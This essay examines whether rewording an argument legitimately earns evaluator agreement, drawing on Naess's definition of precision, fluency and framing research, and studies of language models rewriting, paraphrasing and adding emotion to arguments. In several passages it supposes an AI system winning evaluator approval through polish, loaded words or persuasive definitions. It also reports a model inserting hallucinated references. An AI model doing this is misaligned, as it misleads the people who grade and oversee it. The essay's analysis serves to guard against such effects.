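The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess studied what makes one wording more precise than another. Radler, in *Arne Naess' Meta-Philosophy*, quotes the definition he gave in 1953. A wording *a* is more precise than a wording *b* if:

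1. every interpretation of *a* is also an interpretation of *b*;
2. *b* has at least one interpretation that *a* lacks;
3. *a* has at least one interpretation.

In other words, the interpretations of *a* are a proper subset of the interpretations of *b*. The third condition excludes nonsense, which has no interpretations and would otherwise count as more precise than any sentence.

The draft of the reminder-call argument begins, "Patients miss 20 of every 100 appointments without telephone reminders and 15 of every 100 with them." This could mean that the calls stop 5 in every 100 patients from missing their appointments. It could also mean only that patients who got calls missed fewer appointments than other patients, perhaps because the staff mostly called people who were reliable anyway. The clear version has the phrase "preventing 5", which makes sense only if the calls caused the difference.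 It is therefore more precise by Naess's definition, and an evaluator who doubts that the calls caused the difference can see that the argument depends on that claim.

Writing out 5 × £30 = £150 helps in another way, by saving the reader a step without ruling out any interpretation of the draft. The textbook chapter *Clarifying Arguments* quotes the philosopher Brand Blanshard's remark that a writer can achieve either clarity or precision without the other. An insurance policy may leave no doubt about what it covers and still be very hard to follow.

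Making a wording more precise is also different from making a claim more specific. "By a quarter" has only one meaning, though it fits more than one pair of figures. A writer who replaces it with "from 20 to 15" adds information, because nobody would take "by a quarter" to mean that.

To apply the definition, we need to know which interpretations a wording has. In his early work, Naess investigated this with questionnaires that asked people whether different statements meant the same to them. Radler quotes the philosopher Ingemund Gullvåg's version of the definition, which counts only the interpretations that many people would give in many situations. Without such a restriction, one reader's eccentric misreading could change how precise a sentence is. Developers could similarly ask a few evaluators what they take the draft to mean before anyone rewrites it.

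### The most favourable reading

A writer can follow Naess's definition exactly and still misrepresent an argument. The draft gives the cost of 100 calls as £50, which may or may not include the receptionist's time. Suppose a writer changes this to "Making 100 calls costs £50, including staff time." The new wording is more precise because it allows only one of the original interpretations. But if the £50 covers only telephone charges and staff time costs another £120, the calls cost £170 and save £150. The writer has chosen the only interpretation on which the argument works, even though the clinic's figures don't support it.

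Naess's definition permits this because it compares the interpretations of two wordings without considering which interpretation the author meant. Radler explains that the same vague expression can be made more precise in several ways. He also questions whether the process can be neutral, arguing that if people learn a lot from a more precise version, whoever produced it did more than record what the words already meant. In this example, the evaluator learns that the £50 includes staff time, and someone should have evidence for that.

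The principle of charity can make the problem worse by favouring the writer's interpretation. Lumer (2002), in *Interpreting Arguments*, instead defends reconstructing what the arguer intended. He points out that the intended argument need not be valid, because people make mistakes in reasoning. This approach suits evaluators better, because finding such mistakes is a large part of their job. Charity is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether there is any good case for reminder calls. But if she repairs the argument before evaluators see it, their approval is evidence about the repaired argument, and she shouldn't use it to reward the system for the original one.

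If an AI system wrote the draft, it may not have meant either interpretation of "cost". The writer can still check the clinic's accounts to find out what the £50 covers. If the accounts don't show this, she can write, "Making 100 calls costs £50, but it is unclear whether this includes staff time." This will probably win less agreement than the favourable version, but the evaluator will know what she needs to find out.

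### Understanding and ease

Even a faithful rewording can win agreement for the wrong reason. A text that is easier to understand is usually easier to read, and people may mistake that feeling of ease, which psychologists call fluency, for a sign of truth. According to Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, fluency depends partly on the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting or a font, the quality of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, none of which affects whether a claim is true.

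In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colours that were easy to read, such as blue and red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more legible ones true significantly more often. The colour of the text is not evidence of where Osorno is, since blue would make "Osorno is in Peru" just as easy to read.

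People tend to believe statements more when they are easier to see, but the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Other researchers have since confirmed this tendency, including Unkelbach in 2007 and Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke in 2008. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and has a larger effect on belief, about 0.49 standard deviations in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues.

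People can partly unlearn the habit of treating ease as a sign of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained participants to associate ease with falsehood instead. This was harder when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast. Evaluators who often see polished but flawed arguments might likewise learn to trust polish less, but they might also start to distrust clear arguments that are sound.

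Trusting a statement that comes easily to mind makes sense in ordinary life, because such statements are often true. Most of us have heard "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Spain", for example. But an AI system can make almost any argument easy to read with very little effort. When it does, an evaluator can no longer judge much about whether the argument is sound from how easily it reads.

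These experiments may overstate the danger for some parts of an argument and understate it for others. The students were judging isolated facts that many of them couldn't check, whereas an evaluator can check that 5 × £30 is £150. Fluency may matter more when she judges the claim that a missed appointment wastes £30, because she can't test it from the text.

Fluency might also affect how long an evaluator keeps checking. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, suggests that because people can't investigate everything thoroughly, they tend to use the feeling of clarity as a signal to stop thinking. If so, an evaluator who sees the multiplication may feel that she has checked the argument and never ask where the £30 came from.

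Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis and supports it partly by showing how much it would explain. Conspiracy theories, for example, offer a quick explanation of almost any event, and official statistics such as the Human Development Index reduce a country's quality of life to a single number. People who want to create a false sense of clarity have an advantage over honest explainers because they don't have to be accurate. Nguyen thinks the people who fall for this are using a reasonable shortcut, and aren't simply lazy or gullible. An evaluator with hundreds of arguments to grade has little choice but to use shortcuts too.

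A poor explanation can also produce a feeling of understanding. Nguyen discusses the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argues that scientists should largely ignore this feeling and judge an explanation by whether it helps them make good predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit science, where a community can test an idea over generations, but not everyday decisions. Evaluators are often in a hurry, but developers can still ask them to make a prediction, such as whether the calls would still save more than they cost if they prevented only 2 missed appointments in every 100. An evaluator who has understood the argument can work out that the calls would save £60 and cost £50, while one who merely found it easy to read may not be able to answer.

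In Nguyen's account, people who really understand something can see how its parts are connected, produce new explanations and explain it to others. The feeling of clarity doesn't guarantee any of these abilities, so asking evaluators to use the argument is more informative than asking whether they found it clear.

Warning evaluators to be careful may not be enough. Nie (2024) argues in *The dark side of clarity* that when something seems clearly true, that experience can sometimes compel a person to believe it. If that happened to an evaluator, she might know that the clear style was affecting her and still be unable to set its influence aside.

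### Restatements that persuade

Some experiments have measured the effect of a speaker restating their own claim. Koszowy and colleagues asked 69 people to rate the persuasiveness of 96 short statements on a slider. Each statement had two sentences, and only the second varied. For example, after "It's disgraceful to behave in such a way," participants might read a restatement ("This country also thinks it's disgraceful"), a neutral filler ("This is how I would describe this behaviour") or an added argument ("This will have an impact on people's support").

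Statements with a restatement scored about 48, 5 points higher than those with filler and 3 points lower than those with an added argument. The type of second sentence explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings. Differences between participants and between statements explained much more.

A reviewer of the paper suggested that participants might have been rating something like clarity rather than persuasiveness. Koszowy and colleagues replied that the filler sentences clarified the first sentence, yet received the lowest ratings. But a filler like "This is how I would describe this behaviour" clarifies very little, so their reply doesn't settle the question. The restatement in the example also adds the claim that the rest of the country agrees with the speaker. Someone could find that persuasive because public agreement seems like evidence.

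Younis and colleagues followed this up with separate conditions for restatements that were more specific than the original and ones that were more general. In their main experiment, 180 people each rated the persuasiveness of 32 statements. In a separate experiment, 179 people rated how trustworthy the speaker seemed, and in another, 93 people rated how similar the two sentences were in content. The average ratings were:

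| Second sentence | Persuasiveness | Trustworthiness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 46.95 | 51.44 | 30.16 |
| More specific restatement | 49.17 | 53.80 | 67.14 |
| More general restatement | 47.16 | 52.07 | 70.68 |
| Added argument | 50.77 | 51.07 | 33.54 |

The specific restatement was 2.2 points more persuasive than filler, a statistically significant difference. Younis and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. They treated a factor above 3 as substantial evidence for a difference, a factor below 0.3 as substantial evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. By this standard, there was substantial evidence that added arguments were more persuasive than filler and that general restatements were not, but no substantial evidence that specific restatements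 were more persuasive.

The later experiment supports the earlier result less strongly than it first appears to. Koszowy and colleagues used equal numbers of specific and general restatements and found a combined advantage over filler of 5 points. With the same mix, the later experiment would have found an advantage of only about 1.2 points. Differences in design might explain some of the gap.

The evidence on trust is stronger. Speakers who gave a specific restatement seemed more trustworthy than those who used filler or added an argument, and the evidence for both differences was substantial. Yet participants in the similarity experiment thought the restatements largely repeated the original sentence. Younis and colleagues conclude that a specific restatement can work like an argument without people recognising it as one. They suggest that people become more critical when they notice someone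 arguing with them, and that a restatement doesn't have this effect.

If this is right, evaluators may scrutinize a restated premise less than a new one. But the experiments didn't measure how critically participants read. Younis and colleagues acknowledge that people can find two sentences similar and still regard one as an argument. People may also trust specific claims simply because they make a speaker sound knowledgeable.

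Specific restatements can also persuade by adding content. One original sentence was "Drones offer you the ability to conduct extremely discriminate strikes on an opponent." In its specific restatement, the technology could "hit hostile vehicles in a much more precise way than ever before." The restatement added the vehicles and the comparison with earlier weapons. If a participant found the pair more persuasive, she may have been responding to these additions. By Naess's definition, the restatement isn't a more precise version of the original, because few people would take the original to mean this.

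The general restatement in the same example also compared drones with earlier weapons, so extra content doesn't always produce a measurable gain. All these experiments added a sentence instead of replacing a confusing one with a clear one. None tested whether participants understood the claim better, and they don't show what would happen if a rewriter made the original clearer without adding anything.

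### What models change when they improve an argument

Language models often rewrite whole arguments. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six models to improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, then compared the results with the originals using 57 measures. They excluded two models from the analysis because the output was barely legible. Much of the detailed analysis concerns the strongest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

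The models usually shortened the essays, by an average of about 5% to 37% depending on the set of texts, though the very short texts grew by about 40%. Llama 3.1 used more words of four to six syllables and often merged sentences, averaging almost eight merges per text in one set of essays. It rarely added or deleted whole sentences, but it sometimes added headings or bullet points.

It is doubtful whether these changes made the arguments easier to understand. Rewriting by the larger models lowered the essays' scores on standard reading-ease formulas, which generally penalise long words and sentences. Huber and Niklaus nevertheless conclude that the longer words increased information density without harming readability. They also found that the rewritten essays had a simpler rhetorical structure, according to software that analyses how parts of a text relate to each other. These results may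 be compatible, since a text can be better organised and still be harder to read sentence by sentence. Only a test on readers could show whether the rewritten essays were clearer overall.

Scores for persuasiveness and coherence rose in almost every comparison, but the researchers had prompted language models to assign them. If the models give higher scores to the kind of polish that models produce, the scores would rise whether or not the arguments had improved.

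Huber and Niklaus also asked two reviewers with a background in computer science to compare 20 pairs of texts from each set without knowing which version was the original. On average, the reviewers preferred the rewritten version 79% of the time, but they agreed with each other on only 66% of the pairs. If each had always picked one version or the other, and had chosen the rewritten one 79% of the time regardless of content, they would have agreed on about 67% of the pairs (0.79² + 0.21²). The reviewers seem to have liked the rewritten style in general, but their choices give little evidence that they could tell which arguments had improved.

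Reading some of the texts reveals problems that the scores can miss. One student argued that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. Huber and Niklaus doubted that this was a realistic risk and thought a better version would explain the claim or remove it, but Llama 3.1 did neither. In some essays that cited references, it also added new ones, which Huber and Niklaus describe as hallucinated. Adding an invented reference is much more than a change of style, because it gives readers a false reason to believe a claim.

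Huber and Niklaus acknowledge that they didn't test the texts on users or assess whether the arguments were logically sound. Their measures therefore capture polish much better than understanding. A rewritten essay could score higher on persuasiveness and coherence and still make readers less likely to question the cars on the stairs.

### Making flaws easier to see

This suggests a criterion for deciding when greater clarity justifies greater agreement. If a rewording helps evaluators understand an argument, the same kind of rewording should also help them find its flaws. There is no reason to expect this from a rewording that only makes the text feel easier, and it may make flaws harder to find.

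Suppose 100 evaluators read the convoluted draft and 60 of them do the multiplication. Those who do it always reach the right verdict, and half of the other 40 accept the argument anyway. If a missed appointment wastes £30, the 60 who did the multiplication and 20 of those who didn't accept the argument, for a total of 80. If a missed appointment wastes £8 and the conclusion stays the same, the 60 reject the argument, but 20 of the others still accept it.

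A rewording could get more evaluators to do the sum, or it could make the rest readier to agree. The table shows how many of the 100 would accept each argument:

| Effect of the rewording | Do the sum | Share of the others who accept | Accept at £30 (sound) | Accept at £8 (flawed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the draft) | 60 | 50% | 80 | 20 |
| Better understanding | 90 | 50% | 95 | 5 |
| Greater ease | 60 | 80% | 92 | 32 |
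| Greater ease and less checking | 40 | 80% | 88 | 48 |
| Better understanding and greater ease | 90 | 80% | 98 | 8 |

Every rewording in the table increases agreement with the sound argument. Developers who looked only at that argument would see little difference between better understanding (95 acceptances) and greater ease (92). With the flawed argument, better understanding cuts acceptances from 20 to 5, while greater ease raises them to 32. If ease also leads evaluators to stop checking, as Nguyen fears, 48 of them accept the flawed argument, which supports calls that lose money.

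In this invented example, acceptances of the flawed argument still fall from 20 to 8 when the text becomes both easier to understand and more pleasant to read. A pleasant style need not disqualify a rewording, because what matters is whether evaluators become better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. Plain words and short sentences may well make a text both clearer and more pleasant, and it would be a mistake to make it ugly just to avoid pleasing readers.

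The criterion has to cover more than the flaw the rewording exposes. The clear version makes a mistake in the multiplication obvious, but it is no better than the draft at showing whether the £50 includes staff time. If staff time costs another £120 for every 100 calls, evaluators can check every step of the arithmetic and still approve calls that lose the clinic £20 per hundred.

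## When vivid and emotional wording is legitimate

An evaluator can get every figure right and still not take the result seriously enough. Vivid wording (concrete, sensory or emotionally charged) might correct that, but it might also upset her so much that she stops checking the figures.

Psychologists have found some evidence that emotion can impair reasoning and some that it can help. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 study by Isabelle Blanchette in which emotional content made people less accurate at reasoning about "if" statements. It also cites later work by Blanchette and two colleagues suggesting that emotion sometimes helps when it is relevant to the problem. Some studies link good moods to better critical thinking, while others link them to worse.

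Researchers who build software to detect fallacies often count an appeal to emotion as a fallacy. Chen and colleagues think this is sometimes wrong, because people can have good reasons for an emotion. If your house is burning, you are justified in feeling afraid, and a warning that left you calm would have failed to convey something important. But even justified fear can interfere with judgment. You may be so frightened that you run for the front door when the back door is closer.

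### Emotions that suit the facts

Noggle's standard, that an emotion should be appropriate to the situation, covers both the kind of emotion and its strength. Sadness is appropriate to Maria's illness because the illness is a loss. If her story makes evaluators angry with the clinic, their anger is appropriate only if the clinic wronged her, either by not making a call it owed her or in some other way.

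What people feel doesn't settle what they should feel. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Sentimentalism* explains that something is fearsome if it merits fear, which is different from causing it. If Maria's story frightens all 100 evaluators, developers have learned that it frightens people, but not that missed appointments are dangerous. Asking what a virtuous person would feel doesn't settle what people should feel either, because virtuous people don't fear everything that merits fear.

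An emotion can also be appropriate to its object without supporting the conclusion. Fear of a fire is a reason to leave the house, but not to buy one brand of extinguisher over another.

It is harder to get the strength right than the kind. Suppose again that one missed appointment in 200 delays a serious diagnosis, and that this holds for the appointments the calls would save. Every 100 calls prevent 5 missed appointments, so the clinic has to make 4,000 calls, at a cost of £2,000, to prevent 200 missed appointments and with them one delayed diagnosis. If Maria is a real patient, a writer could put this next to her story:

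> About one missed appointment in 200 delays a serious diagnosis, as Maria's did. The clinic would need to make 4,000 calls, costing £2,000, to prevent one delay like hers.

This is still sad, but evaluators can now see how rare such cases are. They may disagree about how much to worry, but they will be reacting to the same danger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different restriction, proposed by the political theorist Keith Dowding. His ideal conditions for democratic persuasion prohibit appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share, so a cynic couldn't stir up fear he doesn't feel. But an AI system might not feel anything, in which case the rule would forbid it any emotional wording, even in a fire warning. Fittingness is a more useful criterion for AI systems because it depends on the danger rather than the writer's feelings.

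### Graphic warnings

The usual defence of graphic warnings on cigarette packets is that smokers can know a risk without properly feeling it. Some of their feelings about cigarettes may also come from advertising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the complaint that advertisers linked the vitality of the Marlboro man to a product that causes lung cancer. If such advertising helped to make smoking feel healthy, pictures of the damage it does may help to correct that.

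When American tobacco companies challenged the warnings in court, they argued that the warnings were emotionally charged anti-smoking messages and that people already overestimate the risks of smoking. The second is the more serious objection, because if smokers were already more afraid than the danger merits, an accurate photograph could push their fear further out of proportion.

*Art of Medicine* (2013), however, reports that a judge who dissented when an appeals court ruled against the warnings cited studies from 2000 to 2007. These found that many current and potential smokers were not adequately informed about the range and size of the risks or how addictive tobacco is. This supports the warnings but complicates the usual defence of them. A smoker who didn't know about a disease learns a new fact from the label, so if she then quits, it may be because of the fact rather than the photograph.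 Maria's story raises the same problem, because it adds a premise about health as well as an emotional style. To find out what the picture contributes, researchers would have to give every smoker the facts and show the picture to only some of them.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites an estimate, based on Canada's experience, that introducing graphic warnings in 2012 would have reduced the number of adult smokers in the United States by 5.3 to 8.6 million in 2013. That would be a strong reason to print the warnings, but it wouldn't show that the fear they cause matches the danger of smoking, since exaggerated photographs might have reduced smoking even more.

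American courts have disagreed about whether the warnings state facts. One appeals court described them as factual, if graphic, while another held that they did not convey "factual, uncontroversial information". The Supreme Court has since declined to review a third court's ruling that the warnings do not violate the right to free speech, though the campaign notes that other issues are still being litigated. These rulings decide what a government may require, and the law may allow a warning that frightens some people too much.

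A legal article summarised in Public Citizen's *Visual Gut Punch* defends the idea behind such warnings. Its author argues that a disclosure doesn't bypass reason just because it appeals to emotion, and that many warnings necessarily express a value along with a fact. On this view, the constitutional worry is about insisting on a controversial value, and few people dispute that lung cancer is bad. But if an AI system wrote that a clinic without reminder calls "puts money before people", it would be expressing a value that the clinic's managers might well dispute, and presenting it as a description of them.

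### Loaded words

A loaded word both describes and evaluates something. *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021) cites survey research by Kenneth Rasinski (1989), in which only 20% of Americans favoured more spending on "welfare", but 65% thought the government was spending too little on "assistance to the poor".

Chakrabarty and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing a phrase's denotation (what it refers to) from its connotation (the attitude or feeling it carries). They give "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" as two phrases with the same denotation, but a child with no job could be one of the "illegal aliens" without being one of the "undocumented workers". The phrases in the survey may differ in the same way, because "assistance to the poor" could include soup kitchens and school meals, which many people wouldn't call welfare. Some of the 45-point gap may therefore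 reflect what people thought the question was about.

In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a related technique, which he called persuasive definition. The speaker takes a word that already carries approval or disapproval and changes what it describes, relying on listeners to keep their old attitude. For example, the speaker might tell people who admire "culture", by which they mean wide reading, that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they will start to admire sensitive people, whether or not the speaker has given them a reason to.

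An AI system could do this to the reminder-call argument by adding, "Real care means contacting patients before they can forget." Everyone agrees that a clinic should care for its patients. They agree because "care" ordinarily means things like treating people competently and kindly, which a clinic can do without calling anyone. An evaluator who accepts the definition may feel she has already accepted the calls.

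Writing out the argument helps show which of its claims have evidence. If an AI system writes that a clinic "abandons" 20 patients in every 100, an analyst can replace this with two claims: that 20 patients in every 100 miss their appointments, and that the clinic has given up on them. The analyst has figures for the first claim but no evidence for the second.

A loaded word is legitimate when the facts support both the description and the judgment it conveys. If a guard beats a prisoner for fun, "cruel" is accurate, and a report that calls the beating "discipline" is more misleading than one that calls it cruelty.

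*ENTRUST* was an early attempt to automate the choice. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a language model on about 271,000 pairs of sentences from an online debating forum. The sentences in each pair differed in the emotional associations of a few words. Their system reworded partisan arguments to sound more trustworthy and fear appeals to sound less frightening. It wrote several versions of each, and a second model picked the one that followed most closely from the original.

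People hired online rated the results on five-point scales. Trustworthiness rose from 3.24 to 3.52 for the partisan arguments, and fear fell from 3.36 to 2.39 for the fear appeals. The rewordings scored 3.30 for keeping the original meaning. Rewordings by human experts scored 3.63, so even the experts didn't keep the meaning perfectly.

Some of the substitutions seem to change more than connotation. In a sentence about the US government's "targeted killing" of people linked to terrorism, the system replaced that phrase with "extrajudicial execution". Chakrabarty and colleagues present this as a sign that the system adapts its wording to the context. But "extrajudicial" adds the claim that no court authorised the killings, and the new phrase does not seem less partisan than the old one.

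### Adding and removing emotion

Larger language models can change the emotional tone of a whole passage. Chen and Eger (2025) used one of them, GPT-4o, in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* to test whether people's judgments change with the tone. They collected 250 test cases in English and German from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a set of short arguments that people had written for earlier research.

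Each case started with two different arguments for the same side of an issue, one emotional and one not. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to remove emotion and the unemotional one to add it. Five people then judged which argument in each pair was more convincing, or called it a draw, first with the original texts and then with one or both replaced by the new versions. If someone preferred the emotional argument at first but preferred its rival once GPT-4o had removed the emotion, emotion had counted in the argument's favour. Chen and Eger avoided asking people to compare an argument with its own rewording, because their answers might have reflected what they thought about whether emotion ought to count.

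The judgment stayed the same in 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the source of the arguments. This measure is fairly insensitive, because if one argument is much better than the other, a change of tone could make it somewhat more or less convincing without changing which of them wins. On the other hand, some judgments would have changed even if people had seen the same two texts twice.

When judgments did change, the direction depended on the source. Across the three sets of parliamentary arguments, emotion helped an average of 8 percentage points more often than it hurt. In British debates on war and migration, judgments stayed the same 56% of the time and emotion helped 25% of the time. In German debates on similar subjects, judgments stayed the same 60% of the time and emotion helped 20% of the time, which leaves about 20% where it hurt, so its advantage there must have been small.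 On the online portal, emotion helped roughly 18% of the time and hurt about as often. With the short German arguments, on subjects such as health and law, it helped only 14% of the time and hurt 30% of the time.

Chen and Eger conclude that when emotion has an effect, it more often makes an argument more convincing. Their overall results support this only narrowly. The five sets of arguments were the same size, so the average advantage is (3 × 8 + 0 − 16) / 5, or less than 2 percentage points. The difference between political speeches and factual arguments is much larger. Chen and Eger suggest that the German arguments concerned subjects that call for factual evidence, where emotion may be less useful or even harmful. If so, people's judgments roughly matched the fittingness criterion.

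The conclusion also depends on whether GPT-4o changed only the emotion. Three people rated each of 50 pairs of original and reworded texts for similarity of content, and the average rating was 4.5 out of 5. A score of 4 meant the same claims with minor differences, and 5 meant identical content in a different style. But experiments by Younis and colleagues suggest that people tend to overlook such differences.

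In one of Chen and Eger's examples, the claim is that sharks can get cancer. The unemotional text includes the fact that scientists have already found cancer in sharks, which nearly proves the claim. GPT-4o's emotional version calls sharks majestic and misunderstood, describes cancer as cruel and laments the pollution of the oceans, but leaves out the scientists' finding. Chen and Eger present this as a case where emotion made an argument less convincing, but readers may have been less convinced because the best evidence was missing.

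The same researchers gave the comparisons to 11 language models from four families, ranging from half a billion parameters to more than 70 billion. All date from 2024 or earlier, so newer model judges may behave differently. On average, the models responded to emotion much as people did. Their judgments stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of comparisons, and all but one favoured emotional versions more often than they marked them down.

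The prompt affected some models' judgments. When it included a sample answer that criticised an argument for logical fallacies, GPT-3.5 and the smallest model marked emotional versions down more often than they favoured them, perhaps because they treated the emotion as a fallacy.

However, the models were poor at predicting which arguments people would find more convincing, or whether emotion would help or hurt a given argument. With the best of three prompts for each model, they scored between 0.27 and 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score about 0.33. The larger models generally did better. So even if emotion sways a model judge about as often as it sways people, a developer may not be able to use that judge to identify the texts that sway people.

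### Emotional versions of flawed arguments

A change in convincingness doesn't show whether people judged an argument more or less accurately. Chen and colleagues, who include both researchers from the convincingness study, addressed this by using arguments with known flaws. They took 200 short examples from educational websites, covering five fallacies: generalising from too few cases, mistaking a sequence of events for cause and effect, arguing in a circle, appealing to popularity, and attacking a person instead of a claim. Four language models then produced 800 emotional rewordings.

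In a preliminary test with eight models, Chen and colleagues compared four ways of adding emotion. Storytelling adds a personal anecdote, and imagery adds a sentence that evokes a mental picture. The other two only change words. Loaded words carry strong approval or disapproval, while "vivid language", used here in a narrower sense than usual, means descriptive, sensory or emotionally charged words. Student annotators checked whether each new version kept the original's claim, evidence and reasoning. The versions with vivid language did so in only 74% of cases, so the researchers left that method out of the main study.

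They illustrate it with the argument that because the Catholic Church was involved in covering up a scandal, a 102-year-old Catholic neighbour is "guilty as well". In the vivid version, the Church was "complicit" and the neighbour is "equally stained by its moral decay". This wording is more colourful, but the accusations are also stronger. The 74% comes from only about 50 texts, and one model had a perfect score, so a careful writer might do better. Still, it shows that a writer can't assume she can make an argument more vivid without changing its premises.

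The methods the researchers kept can also change an argument. One of their examples is the argument that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people are keeping them. The version with imagery adds an invitation to imagine the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room. That joy is a reason to want a ferret, and a better one than their popularity. A reader who no longer sees a fallacy may be responding partly to the added reason.

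In the main study, three people read each argument. They chose one of the five fallacies or "none", named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues measured how well they identified the fallacies with a score called F1, which takes account of both false alarms and misses. Suppose that 40 arguments are circular, and that readers call 30 arguments circular and are right about 24 of them. Their precision is 24/30, or 0.8, and their recall is 24/40, or 0.6. F1 is twice the product of these numbers divided by their sum:

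2 × 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.69

The researchers averaged the scores for the different categories, so that a common fallacy counted no more than a rare one. The results were:

| Wording | Reasoning kept in the preliminary test | F1 for identifying fallacies | Convincingness (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Imagery | 99% | 0.505 | 0.012 |
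| Loaded words | 87% | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Storytelling | 94% | 0.468 | 0.096 |
| Vivid language | 74% | Not tested | Not tested |

On average, emotional rewording lowered readers' F1 for identifying fallacies by about 14.5%, to roughly 0.48, but raised convincingness by only 0.04 standard deviations. Loaded words made readers worse at identifying fallacies and made the arguments slightly less convincing. A developer who looked only at approval would have missed the drop in F1, and if she had chosen the most convincing wording, she would have picked storytelling, which had the lowest F1.

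Some of the fall in F1 may not matter much to her. Readers had to name the right fallacy, so someone who called a hasty generalisation a mistake about cause and effect lost marks despite noticing that the argument was bad. The share of flawed arguments that readers judged fallacious fell less, from about 91% to 86%, but the share they missed rose by more than half, from about 9% to 14%.

This may also explain why the average rating barely moved. When readers saw no fallacy, they rated an argument about 0.9 standard deviations above average, and their other ratings were mostly close to average or slightly below it. If readers see no fallacy in 5 more arguments out of 100, and each of those gains about one standard deviation, the average rises by 0.05, close to the 0.04 that the researchers measured. The average can therefore barely change even when readers judge a few of the arguments very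 differently.

F1 also varied with the emotion that readers reported. It was 0.528 for enjoyment, between 0.46 and 0.50 for anger, surprise and disgust, 0.437 for no particular emotion, 0.337 for sadness and 0.283 for fear. Fear, sadness and enjoyment were associated with higher convincingness ratings, while anger and disgust were associated with lower ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest that fear and sadness make people less critical, whereas enjoyment makes them more open to an argument without stopping them from seeing its flaws. But the researchers didn't control what anyone felt, and causation could run the other way. A reader who misses the flaw in an argument that something is dangerous has more reason to be afraid than one who notices it. Readers also reported fear least often, so its score, the lowest, comes from relatively few answers.

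People who read the same argument seldom felt the same thing. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they agree completely. It averaged 0.30 for fallacies but only 0.08 for emotions. People could differ this much even if they all answered carefully, since they were reporting their own feelings. These differences make fittingness harder to apply, because a writer has to choose one wording for many readers. Suppose a danger merits 4 points of worry out of 10 and a story adds 3. The story brings a reader who started at 1 to the right level, but takes one who started at 4 up to 7.

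Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the study included no sound arguments. The results therefore can't show whether readers became worse at telling good reasoning from bad or merely more reluctant to call anything a fallacy. They also can't show whether the same stories and images would have helped readers see why a sound argument is convincing.

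## When emphasis and order mislead

A writer can direct an evaluator's attention without using emotional words. "Although the calls cost £50, they save £150" states the same two facts as "Although the calls save £150, they cost £50", but the first sounds like a case for the calls and the second like a case against them. Readers usually expect the main clause to make the point and the "although" clause to concede something. Putting a fact first or repeating it also makes it stand out.

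Writers can also choose between equivalent figures. "A quarter fewer missed appointments" is a relative figure, which gives the change as a share of the starting number, while "5 fewer in 100" is an absolute one. The relative figure sounds larger, but whether it supports making the calls depends on the starting number. If patients miss *m* appointments in every 100 without calls, preventing a quarter of them saves £30 × *m*/4, which exceeds the £50 cost only if *m* is at least 7.

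A framing effect occurs when equivalent descriptions of a choice lead people to decide differently. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie's reference entry *Framing Effects* describes several kinds. People rate the same beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". They are more likely to act when told the disadvantages of not acting than when told the advantages of acting, so "The clinic loses £100 by not calling" would probably persuade more evaluators than "The clinic gains £100 by calling." In the best-known example, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. If they read instead that 400 people will die under the same programme, they tend to prefer the gamble.

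### Survival rates and death rates

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and had to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients in every 100 would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die:

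| | During treatment | By one year | By five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: survive | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Surgery: die | 10 | 32 | 66 |
| Radiation: survive | 100 | 77 | 22 |
| Radiation: die | 0 | 23 | 78 |

*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% of people chose surgery when they read the survival figures, but only 58% when they read the death figures. The wording also affected the physicians. McNeil and colleagues suggested that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. If so, the death figures draw attention to the immediate risk of surgery.

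Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students of medicine, statistics and other subjects, and found a much larger effect. Among those who read the survival figures, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read the death figures. Several students complained that the numbers were wrong. They had added 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths among 100 patients, not realising that the 66 already included the earlier deaths. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, so surgery seems to kill more people by five years when it actually kills fewer. The survival figures are harder to misread in this way, because the 68 survivors at one year are obviously among the 90 who survived treatment.

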